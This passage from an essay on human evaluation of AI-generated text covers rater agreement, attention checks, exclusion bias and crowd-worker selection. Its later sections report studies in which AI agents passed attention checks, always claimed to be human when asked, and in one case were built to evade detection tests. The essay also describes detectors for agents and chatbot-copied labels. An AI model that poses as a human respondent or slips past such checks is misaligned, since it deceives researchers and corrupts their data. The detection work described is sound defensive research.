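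Alpha measures how much raters agree about each story, while the gap is the difference between two averages of 600 scores each. A teacher's score for one story may be a point too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The relevance scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so if the errors were independent, the average of 600 scores would have a standard error of about 0.06, much smaller than the gap of 1.28.

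If one teacher is stricter and marks every story a point lower than the others do, alpha also falls, but both averages fall by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

The researchers also calculated alpha separately for each kind of story, so it leaves out the difference between the kinds, which is what they were looking for. Most of the human stories were fairly coherent, so there was little real variation for the teachers to agree about. The published averages and standard deviations imply that pooling all 400 stories would have given an alpha of about 0.23 for coherence and 0.50 for relevance. These values are better, but the one for coherence is still far below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

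So the teachers' scores are good evidence that GPT-2 wrote worse stories than Reddit users did, but they don't reliably show which of two GPT-2 stories is more enjoyable. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the raters share. For example, workers who see only generated stories may rate them too generously.

### What the teachers disagreed about

Two of the teachers later met the researchers to go over 60 cases of strong disagreement about grammar, coherence or relevance. The teachers first rescored the stories without seeing their old scores. In about 20% of cases the disagreement disappeared, which suggests that one of them had made a mistake the first time. They then discussed the others and reached a consensus on 80% of the stories.

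Some disagreements arose because one teacher had general knowledge that the other lacked. Others came from gaps in the instructions. One teacher gave a story a low score for grammar because it contained slang, while the other gave it a high score because the slang suited the prompt. The disagreements that remained were mostly about how strict to be.

The two teachers might still disagree on the next 60 stories even though they reached agreement in conversation, and one of them may sometimes have given in to the other. The meetings were more useful for showing why they had disagreed. A rule about slang would have prevented some of the disagreement, and the teachers asked for a standard scoring guide. A researcher could hardly hold such a meeting with dozens of anonymous workers who had each rated only a story or two.

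The researchers then repeated the exercise with three certified teachers with whom they had no personal connection, hired through the freelancing platform Upwork for $175 each. Like the first group, these teachers rated human stories higher than GPT-2's on coherence (4.55 against 3.99), relevance and likability, and about the same on grammar. The researchers say that the Upwork teachers agreed with one another more than the first group did, but this is true of only five of the eight alphas. Their alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories was 0.25, less than half the first group's.

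Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the teachers hired on Upwork. If researchers discard 42% of the Mechanical Turk ratings because the workers didn't read the stories, each remaining rating costs about $0.41, which is more than the first group's $0.31 and slightly less than the Upwork teachers' $0.44.

### Choosing better workers

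Defenders of crowdsourcing can reply that the researchers' filters, approval rate and location, were weak, and that a proper test of skill would have found good workers. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tried such a test with document summaries in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all with approval rates of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks.

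The workers went through two stages:

1. In a qualification task, they studied examples, explained the instructions in their own words and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions each. An attention check told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 people passed the check and made no more than one mistake.
2. In an endurance task, they rated 40 summaries over about an hour. Twelve of the 26 finished.

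The attention check eliminated 62 people, or 31%, even though requesters had approved at least 99% of their earlier work. Another 112 passed it but made too many mistakes. Some of these 112 were probably competent, since even a worker with a 90% chance of matching the researchers on each of the 18 answers would fail more than half the time.

Pay may also have influenced who stayed. The qualification task paid $1, which by the researchers' figures came to $2 an hour, and the endurance task paid $7.50 an hour. Some good judges may have dropped out because they had better offers.

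The twelve were then invited to a new task, comparing summaries with a reference summary, and eight completed it. Their alpha was 0.534. A group of 276 workers who had met the same basic requirements but had not been selected for skill had an alpha of 0.080. Filtering that group afterwards by reading time and number of completed tasks left 25 people and hardly changed the agreement.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their selection process produces agreement without guaranteeing correctness. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts. The confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have matched the experts quite well or not at all. GPT-4, which also scored the same questions, had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts, which suggests that the experts' scores weren't just noise.

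It also did not exclude everyone who skimmed. One of the twelve submitted most of the endurance tasks in less time than an average reader would need just to read the article. Removing that worker raised the group's alpha on the task from 0.396 to 0.454.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used a similar process on Prolific. In a job resembling the hotel task, people marked errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, that LLMs had written from data. After a tutorial, 230 people annotated five test texts. The researchers invited the 50 people whose marks matched theirs with an F1 above 0.5, and 45 accepted.

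That standard was demanding enough that some of the researchers might have failed it. Their annotations of the 12 texts from which they drew the test had an average F1 of only 0.444 with one another. Because the test used only five texts, some workers must also have passed partly through luck.

The researchers later examined 108 of the selected workers' marks and judged 49 (45%) fully correct. Another 21 were partly correct or had the wrong label, so about 65% pointed to a real problem. In the hotel study, where workers had taken no qualification task, experts found some problem in 47% of the marks they examined. The two studies used different texts and judges, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the qualification task helping while still leaving many bad marks.

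### Is a filtered crowd still a crowd?

Researchers use crowds because they are cheap, quick and large, and because the workers' opinions are independent of the researchers'. A long selection process reduces all of these advantages. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find twelve people, or about $43 each, before the main task began. At the rate Karpinska and colleagues paid their first group, the same money would have bought three teachers' ratings of more than 500 stories. Selection is economical only if researchers keep using the people they find. Four of the twelve didn't finish the next task within a week, and in 2026 anyone who had built up such a list on Mechanical Turk lost the platform it depended on.

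The workers who pass the test are closer to a small panel of part-time specialists. That may be what a researcher wants, although a panel of eight or twelve has the statistical problems of any small panel. Describing these raters as "Mechanical Turk workers" misleads readers if 94% of the people tested never reached the main task, so a paper should report how many people took the test and how many passed.

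How a test against the researchers' answers affects raters' independence depends on the question. It is a reasonable test of skill when the question has a right answer, such as whether a weather forecast matches the data. Whether a story is enjoyable has no right answer, so if researchers admit only people who share their taste, agreement will rise because they have removed the people who disagreed. For likability, where even the English teachers had alphas at or below zero, it would be better to check that people have read the story and then keep all their opinions, including the unusual ones.

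## Survey experiments: what a failed attention check shows

Excluding people who fail an attention check improves a study only if most of them weren't reading and their answers were distorting the result. Survey researchers have tested both assumptions on far larger samples than studies of AI text usually use. Much of their evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. People who skim should show a smaller effect because they barely take in the text.

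### One hundred experiments, with and without the people who failed

*Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Between 2015 and 2019, four university laboratories in the United States ran 100 studies, five on each of 20 newly discovered treatment effects. The 256,607 participants came from online panels. Each study had an attention check after the experiment and a target of 1,500 people who passed it.

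One laboratory had deleted the data of everyone who failed the attention check, so the comparison covers the other 66 studies and 194,433 people. Of these people, 40% failed. The share who passed ranged from 34% to 87% across studies.

| People included | Average effect | Significant effects, of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.05 | 57 |
| Only those who passed | 0.06 | 57 |
| Only those who failed | 0.02 | 27, five of them in the wrong direction |

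Dropping the people who failed made the average effect about a fifth larger, but the number of significant effects stayed the same because two studies gained significance and two lost it. Cutting a sample by 40% makes the standard error about 29% larger if people's answers vary as much as before, which roughly cancels the increase in the effect.

Lundmark and colleagues conclude that excluding people who failed the attention checks did not change the experiments' substantive findings, and that those people were clearly paying some attention. The average effect among those who failed was a third of the size found among those who passed. This could happen if a third of them read properly and the rest not at all, or if all of them half-read, and we can't tell which from the averages.

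The results also depended on the type of check:

- Manipulation checks, in which people had to say which version of the text they had read, worked best. The effect was 0.08 larger among people who passed than among those who failed.
- Blunt instructions, such as "please select 'Slightly disagree' below", gave a difference of 0.04.
- Seriousness checks, in which people said whether researchers should use their data, gave 0.02, which could easily be chance.
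- Trap questions, with an instruction buried in a paragraph about hobbies, gave no difference at all.

People who failed the attention check responded to the experiments as strongly, on average, as people who passed it, so excluding them only wasted data. Researchers who pay for judgements of AI text might therefore do better to check attention with a question about the text itself than with a hidden instruction.

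Careless workers can still distort results. These studies averaged almost 3,000 people each, and a significance test only shows whether an effect exists. Someone measuring the size of the gap between two systems would get 0.05 instead of 0.06. When three workers judge each text, a careless one has a third of the votes.

### Attentive people who give the wrong answer

Failing a check is still a sign of carelessness. Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021), in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, found that people who didn't give the answer an item instructed them to give were also more likely to rush, contradict themselves and give the same response to item after item (straightlining). As in the 66 experiments, excluding them didn't change the substantive results.

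Some people who fail an attention check have read the question carefully. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people think aloud while answering checks such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Participants occasionally gave valid reasons for the "wrong" answer. Items varied considerably in how often this happened, and those written specifically to catch carelessness worked better than improvised ones.

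Researchers can misjudge how a careful person will answer. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, asked people how far they agreed with "I am ffhjhl" and "I am sqnmmp", expecting careful people's answers to be unrelated. On Connect, a platform with a good reputation, the answers had a correlation of 0.99. A careful person who understands neither statement will sensibly answer both the same way. Kay dropped the pair, but a researcher who had used it to exclude people with matching answers would have removed careful people.

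Some people who fail an attention check understand the instruction and refuse to follow it. In two web surveys, Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that 61% of those who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Some people found the checks controlling or annoying. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check, which is easy to add.

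### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of workers are inattentive, and that a check catches 80% of them but also fails 5% of attentive workers. With 1,000 workers, the results are:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Attentive | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The check excludes 12.5% of workers and, as intended, reduces the share who are inattentive, from 10% to 2.3% (20 of 875). But 36% of the excluded workers (45 of 125) were attentive, because attentive workers are so numerous that even a small error rate excludes many of them.

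If 40% of workers are inattentive and the check is equally accurate, only 9% of those who fail were attentive, but 12% of those who pass were inattentive. With the same check, a worker who fails is therefore more likely to have been attentive when inattention is rare, and more careless work gets through when it is common.

A second check can protect careful workers from being excluded over a single failure. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, recommend excluding only people who fail more than one check. If the 1,000 workers in the table take two such checks, and the errors are independent, about 66 fail both, and only two of these are attentive. However, 36 inattentive workers stay in the data, compared with 20 when workers are excluded for failing a single check.

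The error rates here are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because nobody has a separate record of who was reading. The 5% is probably too low for difficult checks. At these error rates, the 76% failure rate in the hotel study's preprint would mean that 95% of the workers were inattentive. It seems more likely that many attentive workers failed the hotel study's checks.

One way to test an attention check is to compare answers with a known fact. CloudResearch, a company that sells access to vetted participants, asked people whether they had gone scuba diving in the past 12 months, which should be true of about 1%. Between 38% and 61% of those who had failed its checks said yes, compared with 3% to 5% of those who had passed. The checks were designed to catch people who say yes to everything, and the scuba question catches the same habit, so the result is weaker evidence about workers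 who are careless in other ways.

### Careless people who pass

Kay's main experiment shows how much carelessness ordinary checks can miss. People rated 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the two ratings should be negatively correlated. All 27 pairs were negatively correlated on both Connect and Prolific, although a few of the correlations were too weak to be statistically significant.

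On Mechanical Turk, 26 of the 27 correlations were significantly positive, both in a sample of 400 open to any US worker and in a sample of 600 workers who had completed over 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. The exception was a pair about being a Democrat or a Republican.

Careless people can make ratings of opposite statements correlate positively because they tend to repeat the same answer. Some agree with everything and others disagree with everything, so the two ratings rise and fall together across people. Random clicking would only pull the correlation towards zero. Suppose that half of a sample is careful, with a correlation of −0.6, and half is careless, with a correlation of 0.9. If the two halves have the same average and spread, the overall correlation is 0.15. In the same way, a worker who gives every story a 4 for grammar, coherence and relevance makes those qualities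 look more closely related than they are.

Kay then removed everyone who took less than two seconds per item, gave the same response to over half of the items in a row, or failed at least two of the four items with an instructed answer. This removed 47% of the open sample, and 18 of the 27 pairs still had a significant positive correlation. In the sample with entry requirements, it removed 61%, and seven pairs still had a significant positive correlation, while 24 still had a correlation above zero. Someone who alternates between "agree" and "strongly agree" avoids the rule against identical responses, and can pass the items with an instructed answer by looking out for them.

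Better samples also contain careless people who pass, but far fewer. In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) studied a large American political survey after the polling company YouGov had removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or gave nonsensical answers. Between 4% and 6% of those left supported two incompatible policies, such as always allowing abortion and banning it in all circumstances. Only about 2% contradicted themselves on both of the topics tested, so some of those who did so on just one may have been attentive for part of the survey. Workers judging a series of texts can likewise pass an early check and still skim later texts.

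### Fourteen valid participants out of 529

The most widely repeated failure rate comes from a mental-health questionnaire that Webb and Tangney ran on Mechanical Turk. They reported in 2022 that at most 14 of their 529 participants (2.6%) were valid, and they blamed bots for much of the bad data.

Cuskley and Sulik reply that most of the 529 never took part, because 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form and 44 abandoned the task. Of the 156 who remained, 16 failed the attention checks. This is about 10%, lower than the 14% to 18% that other researchers have found among motivated or supervised people taking similar checks in person. The 40% failure rate on the consent quiz was normal, since people in laboratories don't read consent forms carefully either.

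In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), Sulik compares using raw Mechanical Turk data to drinking from a river below a sewer outflow. Webb and Tangney treated failed checks as evidence of bots, though people often fail them.

These objections rule out the 2.6% figure, but 14 valid participants out of 156 would still be only 9%. Most of the remaining exclusions were based on completion times and on unusual answers to two open-ended questions, which required at least 20 sentences in total. Cuskley and Sulik estimate that participants were paid about $6 for a task that could take 50 minutes, so bored people may have rushed. They also doubt that the answers were good evidence of bots, since several young people who write that they will get married may simply have similar plans.

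Other evidence suggests that these respondents are people rather than software. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk respondents with a history of giving bad data. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, and the team later met problematic respondents in video interviews. When Kay asked the more experienced Mechanical Turk sample whether they were a large language model, 34% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about the language they spoke. A person with limited English may try hard and still be unable to judge English prose.

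The critics are right about the bots, at least for the period before AI agents could complete surveys, but Mechanical Turk's data still look poor. Cuskley and Sulik themselves cite an estimate that about 40% of its unfiltered workers gave unacceptable data, and Kay's samples from 2024 look worse. Cuskley and Sulik's claim that careful design can fix the problem is more convincing for platforms that vet their participants.

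### Excluding people after they have read different texts

Even an accurate check can bias a comparison if people take it after reading different texts. Suppose two groups of 100 workers rate two equally good summaries, one short and one long. Each group contains 50 patient readers, who give a 3, and 50 hurried readers, who give a 4. Everyone then answers a question about the content. After the short summary, 45 readers of each kind pass, and their average score is 3.5. After the long one, 45 patient readers pass but only 15 hurried ones, and their average is 3.25. Excluding the workers who failed makes the long summary look worse, although the average across each full group was 3.5.

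The exclusions undid the similarity that random assignment had created between the groups. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) lists this kind of exclusion among the typical ways researchers distort their own experiments.

*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) proves that dropping participants who fail a check can bias a comparison even when both groups fail at the same rate. If a text about cricket and a text about baseball each lose 20% of their readers this way, the researcher may end up comparing cricket fans with baseball fans.

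*How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* describes an experiment in which people read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which one it had depicted. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Excluding people who answered incorrectly therefore tends to leave pessimists in the decline group and optimists in the prosperity group, and the researcher may attribute to the story a difference that existed before anyone read it.

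Dropping participants who fail an attention check can also hide an effect. Aronow and colleagues repeated a study of support for a nuclear strike with 2,733 Mechanical Turk workers. In every version the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. Participants then had to say whether nuclear weapons were equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. Some who read the 70% version answered "much more", which counted as a failure, although it is a reasonable opinion about a gap of 20 percentage points. The original study had dropped these participants. When Aronow and colleagues kept them, support for a nuclear strike was almost as high in the 70% version as in the 45% version.

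Lundmark's comparison has the same weakness, because all the checks came after the experiments. This may help explain why five effects were reversed among people who failed the checks, when chance alone would produce only one or two reversals. The good result for manipulation checks is the most doubtful, because those questions were about the text that differed between groups.

A filter based on reading time can cause the same problem. In the short-story study, the 40-second limit removed a much larger share of the ratings from some groups of workers than from others, so the remaining workers may have differed between groups. If each worker instead judges both texts, and the researcher removes all the ratings of any worker who fails the filter, the same people will still have rated both texts.

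The simplest remedy is to give the check before people read anything that differs between groups. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* proposes a "mock vignette", a short practice text with questions about its content, which everyone reads first. It suits studies of AI text well because it tests whether people read the text rather than whether they follow an instruction. The result then applies only to the kind of person who passes. Blatte and Schaffner cite studies in which young people, Black people, men and less educated people failed checks more often, so a strict check may change whose preferences the researcher measures.

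### Choosing the rule before seeing the results

A researcher who picks the exclusion rule after looking at the data can choose the one that gives the best result, perhaps without noticing. In Lundmark's data, 57 effects were significant with everyone included and 57 were significant without the people who failed, but the two sets were not identical. Someone who chose the more favourable analysis for each study could report 59.

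The risk grows with the number of exclusion rules a researcher can choose from. The researcher might drop anyone who missed one check, only those who missed two, or the fastest tenth of workers. When there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive at the usual threshold, and four independent analyses would have a 19% chance of at least one. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

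*Attention by design* (2017) warns of this danger of capitalising on chance. It also found that checks did not consistently make experimental results more significant, and that excluding people who failed them could remove more than 70% of a sample. When so many people are excluded, the choice of exclusion rule can affect the results more than the choice of text does.

The rule for excluding workers has to be specific, and the researcher should publish it before collecting data. It should state how many misses lead to exclusion and what counts as a miss, including in unclear cases, such as when a worker spots a planted error but gives it the wrong label. A small pilot can show whether careful people pass the check while there is still time to rewrite it. If the researcher reports the results for all workers as well as the filtered results, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on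 the exclusions.

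## AI agents in online studies: passing a check no longer proves a human read the text

Attention checks in survey experiments separate careful people from careless ones. Researchers now also have to consider AI agents, which use a language model to operate a web browser, read each page of a study and submit the answers. An agent doesn't skim, so a check for skimming is unlikely to catch it.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass standard attention checks. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and answered survey questions in the roles of many invented Americans. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials.

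More demanding checks did no better at detecting the agent. It correctly answered questions about short scenarios and responded consistently to personality questions worded in opposite directions. Every time it was asked a question meant to make an AI identify itself, it gave the human answer.

Passing an attention check used to be evidence that a person had read the item. Now it is evidence only that either a person or an AI agent read it. Attention checks are still worth including because careless people still fail them, but after those failures are excluded, some of the remaining answers may come from AI agents.

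Westwood did not release the agent's code, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that nobody can validate the result independently. Other evidence is consistent with the result, though. *Brief Commentary*, an article on detecting agents, reports that traditional attention checks caught 2.3% of the 526 agents tested, which included commercial products from OpenAI and Google.

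Rothschild and colleagues also point out that passing a check is only part of what an agent would have to do. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account across many studies and look for suspicious devices and behaviour, and Westwood's agent never had to get past this monitoring. Leib Litman, the CloudResearch co-founder, told the Association for Psychological Science that passing the checks is like robbing a piggy bank, while getting past the platforms is like robbing a vault. The 99.8% therefore measures what an agent can do, and researchers need separate evidence on how many agents are taking part in online studies.

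### How many respondents are agents?

The largest comparison is Gordon and colleagues' preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. The researchers' checks flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% from any other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports the same result as about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1% of about 4,800 from 12 companies. Since the preprint lists only 10 platforms, some of these "companies" were probably separate samples from the same platform.

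Even the flagged responses probably didn't come from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, as is typical of simple scripted bots. When the researchers ran AI agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. This makes the low figures for Mechanical Turk more reassuring but also harder to verify. Researchers can't find such agents by looking for bad data, so the estimate depends on the detector.

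Prolific made the detector and paid for the study. According to Retraction Watch, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 125 agent surveys tested, the true miss rate for those five agents could still be as high as about 2.4%, and it could be higher for agents of a different design.

Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the detector. Gordon and one co-author work for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Gordon thinks careless and dishonest people are a much larger problem than agents. In the study, platforms that recruit their own participants gave better data than marketplaces that pass on participants from many suppliers, and this difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or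 of people using chatbots.

Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, puts the cost of a respondent at a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 from direct panels and $74.43 from marketplaces. Bradley runs Prolific, a direct panel, so this finding also suits the company. Gordon may well be right that careless people are a larger problem than agents, but that doesn't answer Westwood's objection, since careless people could outnumber agents even if the detector missed most of the agents.

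*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on Prolific's detector. The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that flagged many agents and few people. One was based on how respondents typed. Others used instructions that only software would read, or questions that a model answers suspiciously well.

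| Sample | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

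All the other rates were significantly higher than the rate in person, but Prolific's was not, which supports the company's account of its own platform.

These percentages can include people as well as agents, because someone at home who looks up an answer or pastes in text can fail the same tests. That may explain why the rates are so much higher than Gordon's. The samples were also small. For Mechanical Turk, the margin of sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way.

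Better agents could have escaped notice, so Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked outside experts to build some. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, but that agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that people completed in 8.2. It also cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. The cost gives some protection against people who want the fee, but not against someone willing to pay to change a result.

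Researchers can also suspect agents on too little evidence. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of patterns in the response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that these patterns were not enough to show that bots were present. They still warn that online studies are vulnerable, and they support the warning with videos of agents completing three typical experiments.

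### People who consult a chatbot

A person who pastes a task into a chatbot is harder to detect than an agent working alone, because the account and its history are real and a person controls the browser. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues caught every commercial agent that worked alone, but when a person helped ChatGPT Atlas, one of the three products, they caught only 67% of runs. They acknowledge that their tests may not detect people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

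Estimates of this behaviour are much higher than those for agents. In the best-known study, from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts. The estimate comes from one writing task on a platform that has since closed.

A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), used the same kind of task with 161 workers and estimated the rate of LLM use at about a third. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries written before chatbots were common and on summaries by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries with pasted text as AI-written, compared with 9% of the others. It had no information about pasting, so the difference suggests that it was detecting actual LLM use.

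The researchers then tried to prevent chatbot use among 720 workers. Directly asking workers not to use a chatbot, while showing the abstract as an image they couldn't copy text from, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made no significant difference. More than half of the estimated chatbot use remained, although Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom worked on this experiment, call the methods for dealing with it well established. The image is also a weaker obstacle now that chatbots can read images.

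Asking workers whether they used AI is unreliable. Of 31 whose summaries showed strong signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it. Copying and pasting is also an imperfect sign of AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of their answers were obviously AI-written, but if the pilot resembled the Prolific study, many of the others were not AI-written at all.

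In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. This is the share of researchers who had noticed the problem, not the share of answers affected. It was 60% among those with over five years of experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

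They relied mostly on their own judgement. Twenty-eight of the 44 cited an AI-like style and 28 cited very fast completion, while only five used automated detectors. Thirty-one had taken precautions, including 21 who had warned workers against using AI and 19 who had relied on attention checks, which a chatbot can pass. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded the suspicious answers, and six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

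### A written answer and a click

None of these rates applies directly to preference judgements. Summarising an abstract takes effort, and a chatbot does it in seconds. But choosing between two short texts takes one click, so a worker in a hurry can guess faster than they can copy both texts into a chatbot and wait for a reply.

Workers are more tempted to use a chatbot when the texts are long, and when a study has attention checks or pays a bonus for accuracy, because a chatbot will usually succeed where a guess may fail. Copying the texts into a chatbot takes more effort than guessing, but an agent removes most of that difference because it can read two long reports and click an answer itself. Veselovsky and colleagues expected workers to start using chatbots for multiple-choice tasks, but their experiments didn't test this.

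Clicks are also harder to trace than writing. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that most detectors look for differences in style, and a choice of A or B has none. The typing test caught every commercial agent working alone, but it can't be used when workers don't type. A low reported rate of AI use in preference judgements could therefore mean either that the true rate is far below the rate for summaries or that the researchers had no way to detect it.

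Asking workers for a short written reason would give researchers text and typing to examine. But an AI-written reason doesn't prove that a chatbot made the choice, because a worker may read both texts, choose honestly and then have a chatbot write the explanation.

### Better-looking data with less human judgement

Chatbot use can make data look better. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the others did (40.1% against 31.2%). Earlier work had found that this measure closely followed human ratings of quality. The AI-written summaries were also much more similar to one another.

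Similar answers raise inter-annotator agreement. Suppose that careful readers agree on 63% of pairs, as in the first kappa example, for a kappa of 0.26. Now suppose that half the workers copy a chatbot's choices. Two copiers match 95% of the time, while a copier and a careful reader match 63% of the time, as two careful readers do. A quarter of all pairs of workers consist of two copiers, so the average agreement is:

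0.75 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.71

Kappa rises to 0.42. If every worker copied a chatbot's answers, it would be 0.90, above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for reliable data. The pass rate on attention checks would also rise, because workers who would have skimmed the instructions now have a chatbot that reads all of them.

If half the workers copied, half of all three-person panels would include at least two copiers, who would nearly always decide the majority vote. The published label would still look like a human preference. A researcher who used such labels to test an LLM judge could end up comparing one language model with another, so a close match would be poor evidence that the judge agrees with people. Readers can at least take an LLM annotator into account when researchers disclose it.

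The win rate would still be right if the chatbot preferred the same texts as people do. Researchers can't assume this, since they often collect preference judgements to learn whether people's preferences differ from a model's.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found some direct evidence that suspect responses change results. They ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to complete online surveys with AI. Responses that failed their tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. The Mechanical Turk average was 2.33, far above the 0.86 from people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered it to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Some of the flagged answers may have come from people who use AI and sincerely approve of it. Even so, a researcher who trusted the full sample would have greatly overstated how acceptable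 other people find the practice.

### Checks for agents

Platforms and researchers now use authenticity checks, which look for signs of AI use rather than inattention. According to *Authenticity checks*, Prolific introduced one for written answers in May 2025. It added a second in February 2026 that monitors behaviour throughout a study. The best evidence that the second check works is the company's own test on 249 surveys.

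*Brief Commentary* describes questions that people find easy and current AI models find difficult. The questions caught 97.1% of the 526 agents and wrongly flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people on Prolific. If only 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, the questions will catch about 10 agents and flag about 41 people, so four out of five exclusions will be mistakes. Researchers might do better to review flagged respondents than to refuse them payment automatically.

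Checks like these also become outdated. In a test of 34 models released over two years, newer models overcame some of the difficulties older ones had, but had new ones. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend that researchers vary their tests, because the designer of the one agent that always escaped detection knew the tests in advance.

For labelling tasks, researchers can monitor what workers do with the text. Aquilina and colleagues flagged people who copied the Reddit posts, told participants not to use AI, and blocked browsers known to run agents. Copying is a useful signal because it doesn't depend on the worker writing anything. Checking for it misses chatbots that can read the page directly, though, and the researchers accept that no set of precautions can rule out AI use.

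### Looking for copied labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues developed a statistical test that needs only the labels. The researcher has a chatbot answer the same questions, then groups the items by its answers. Within each group, the researcher measures how often a worker's answers match other workers' answers to the same item and how often they match other workers' answers to different items. The worker's score is the first rate minus the second. As in kappa, the subtraction removes chance agreement.

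For example, suppose the chatbot chose A in all 100 pairs of texts. Careful readers each choose A in 70 pairs and B in 30, and any two of them agree on 80. Their answers to different pairs would match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a careful reader scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copied the chatbot chose A every time, and so matches careful readers 70% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different. The copier therefore scores 0, although ordinary agreement of 70% would have looked acceptable.

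The test works only if careful people agree with one another about something that the chatbot misses. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found such agreement in two sets of subjective labels, using five types of language model, as long as the researcher and the copiers used the same model. Their method was also the most robust of those they compared at identifying cheats in mixed groups. But they simulated the cheats, so the result is evidence that the method can work, not that it has cleaned up a real dataset. The method is also less reliable against workers who read the texts and then combine their own judgement with the chatbot's.

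The test is also unsuitable for questions of taste on which careful readers barely agree, such as the English teachers' likability ratings, because a careful reader would score about as low as someone who copied a chatbot.

### Supervised annotation

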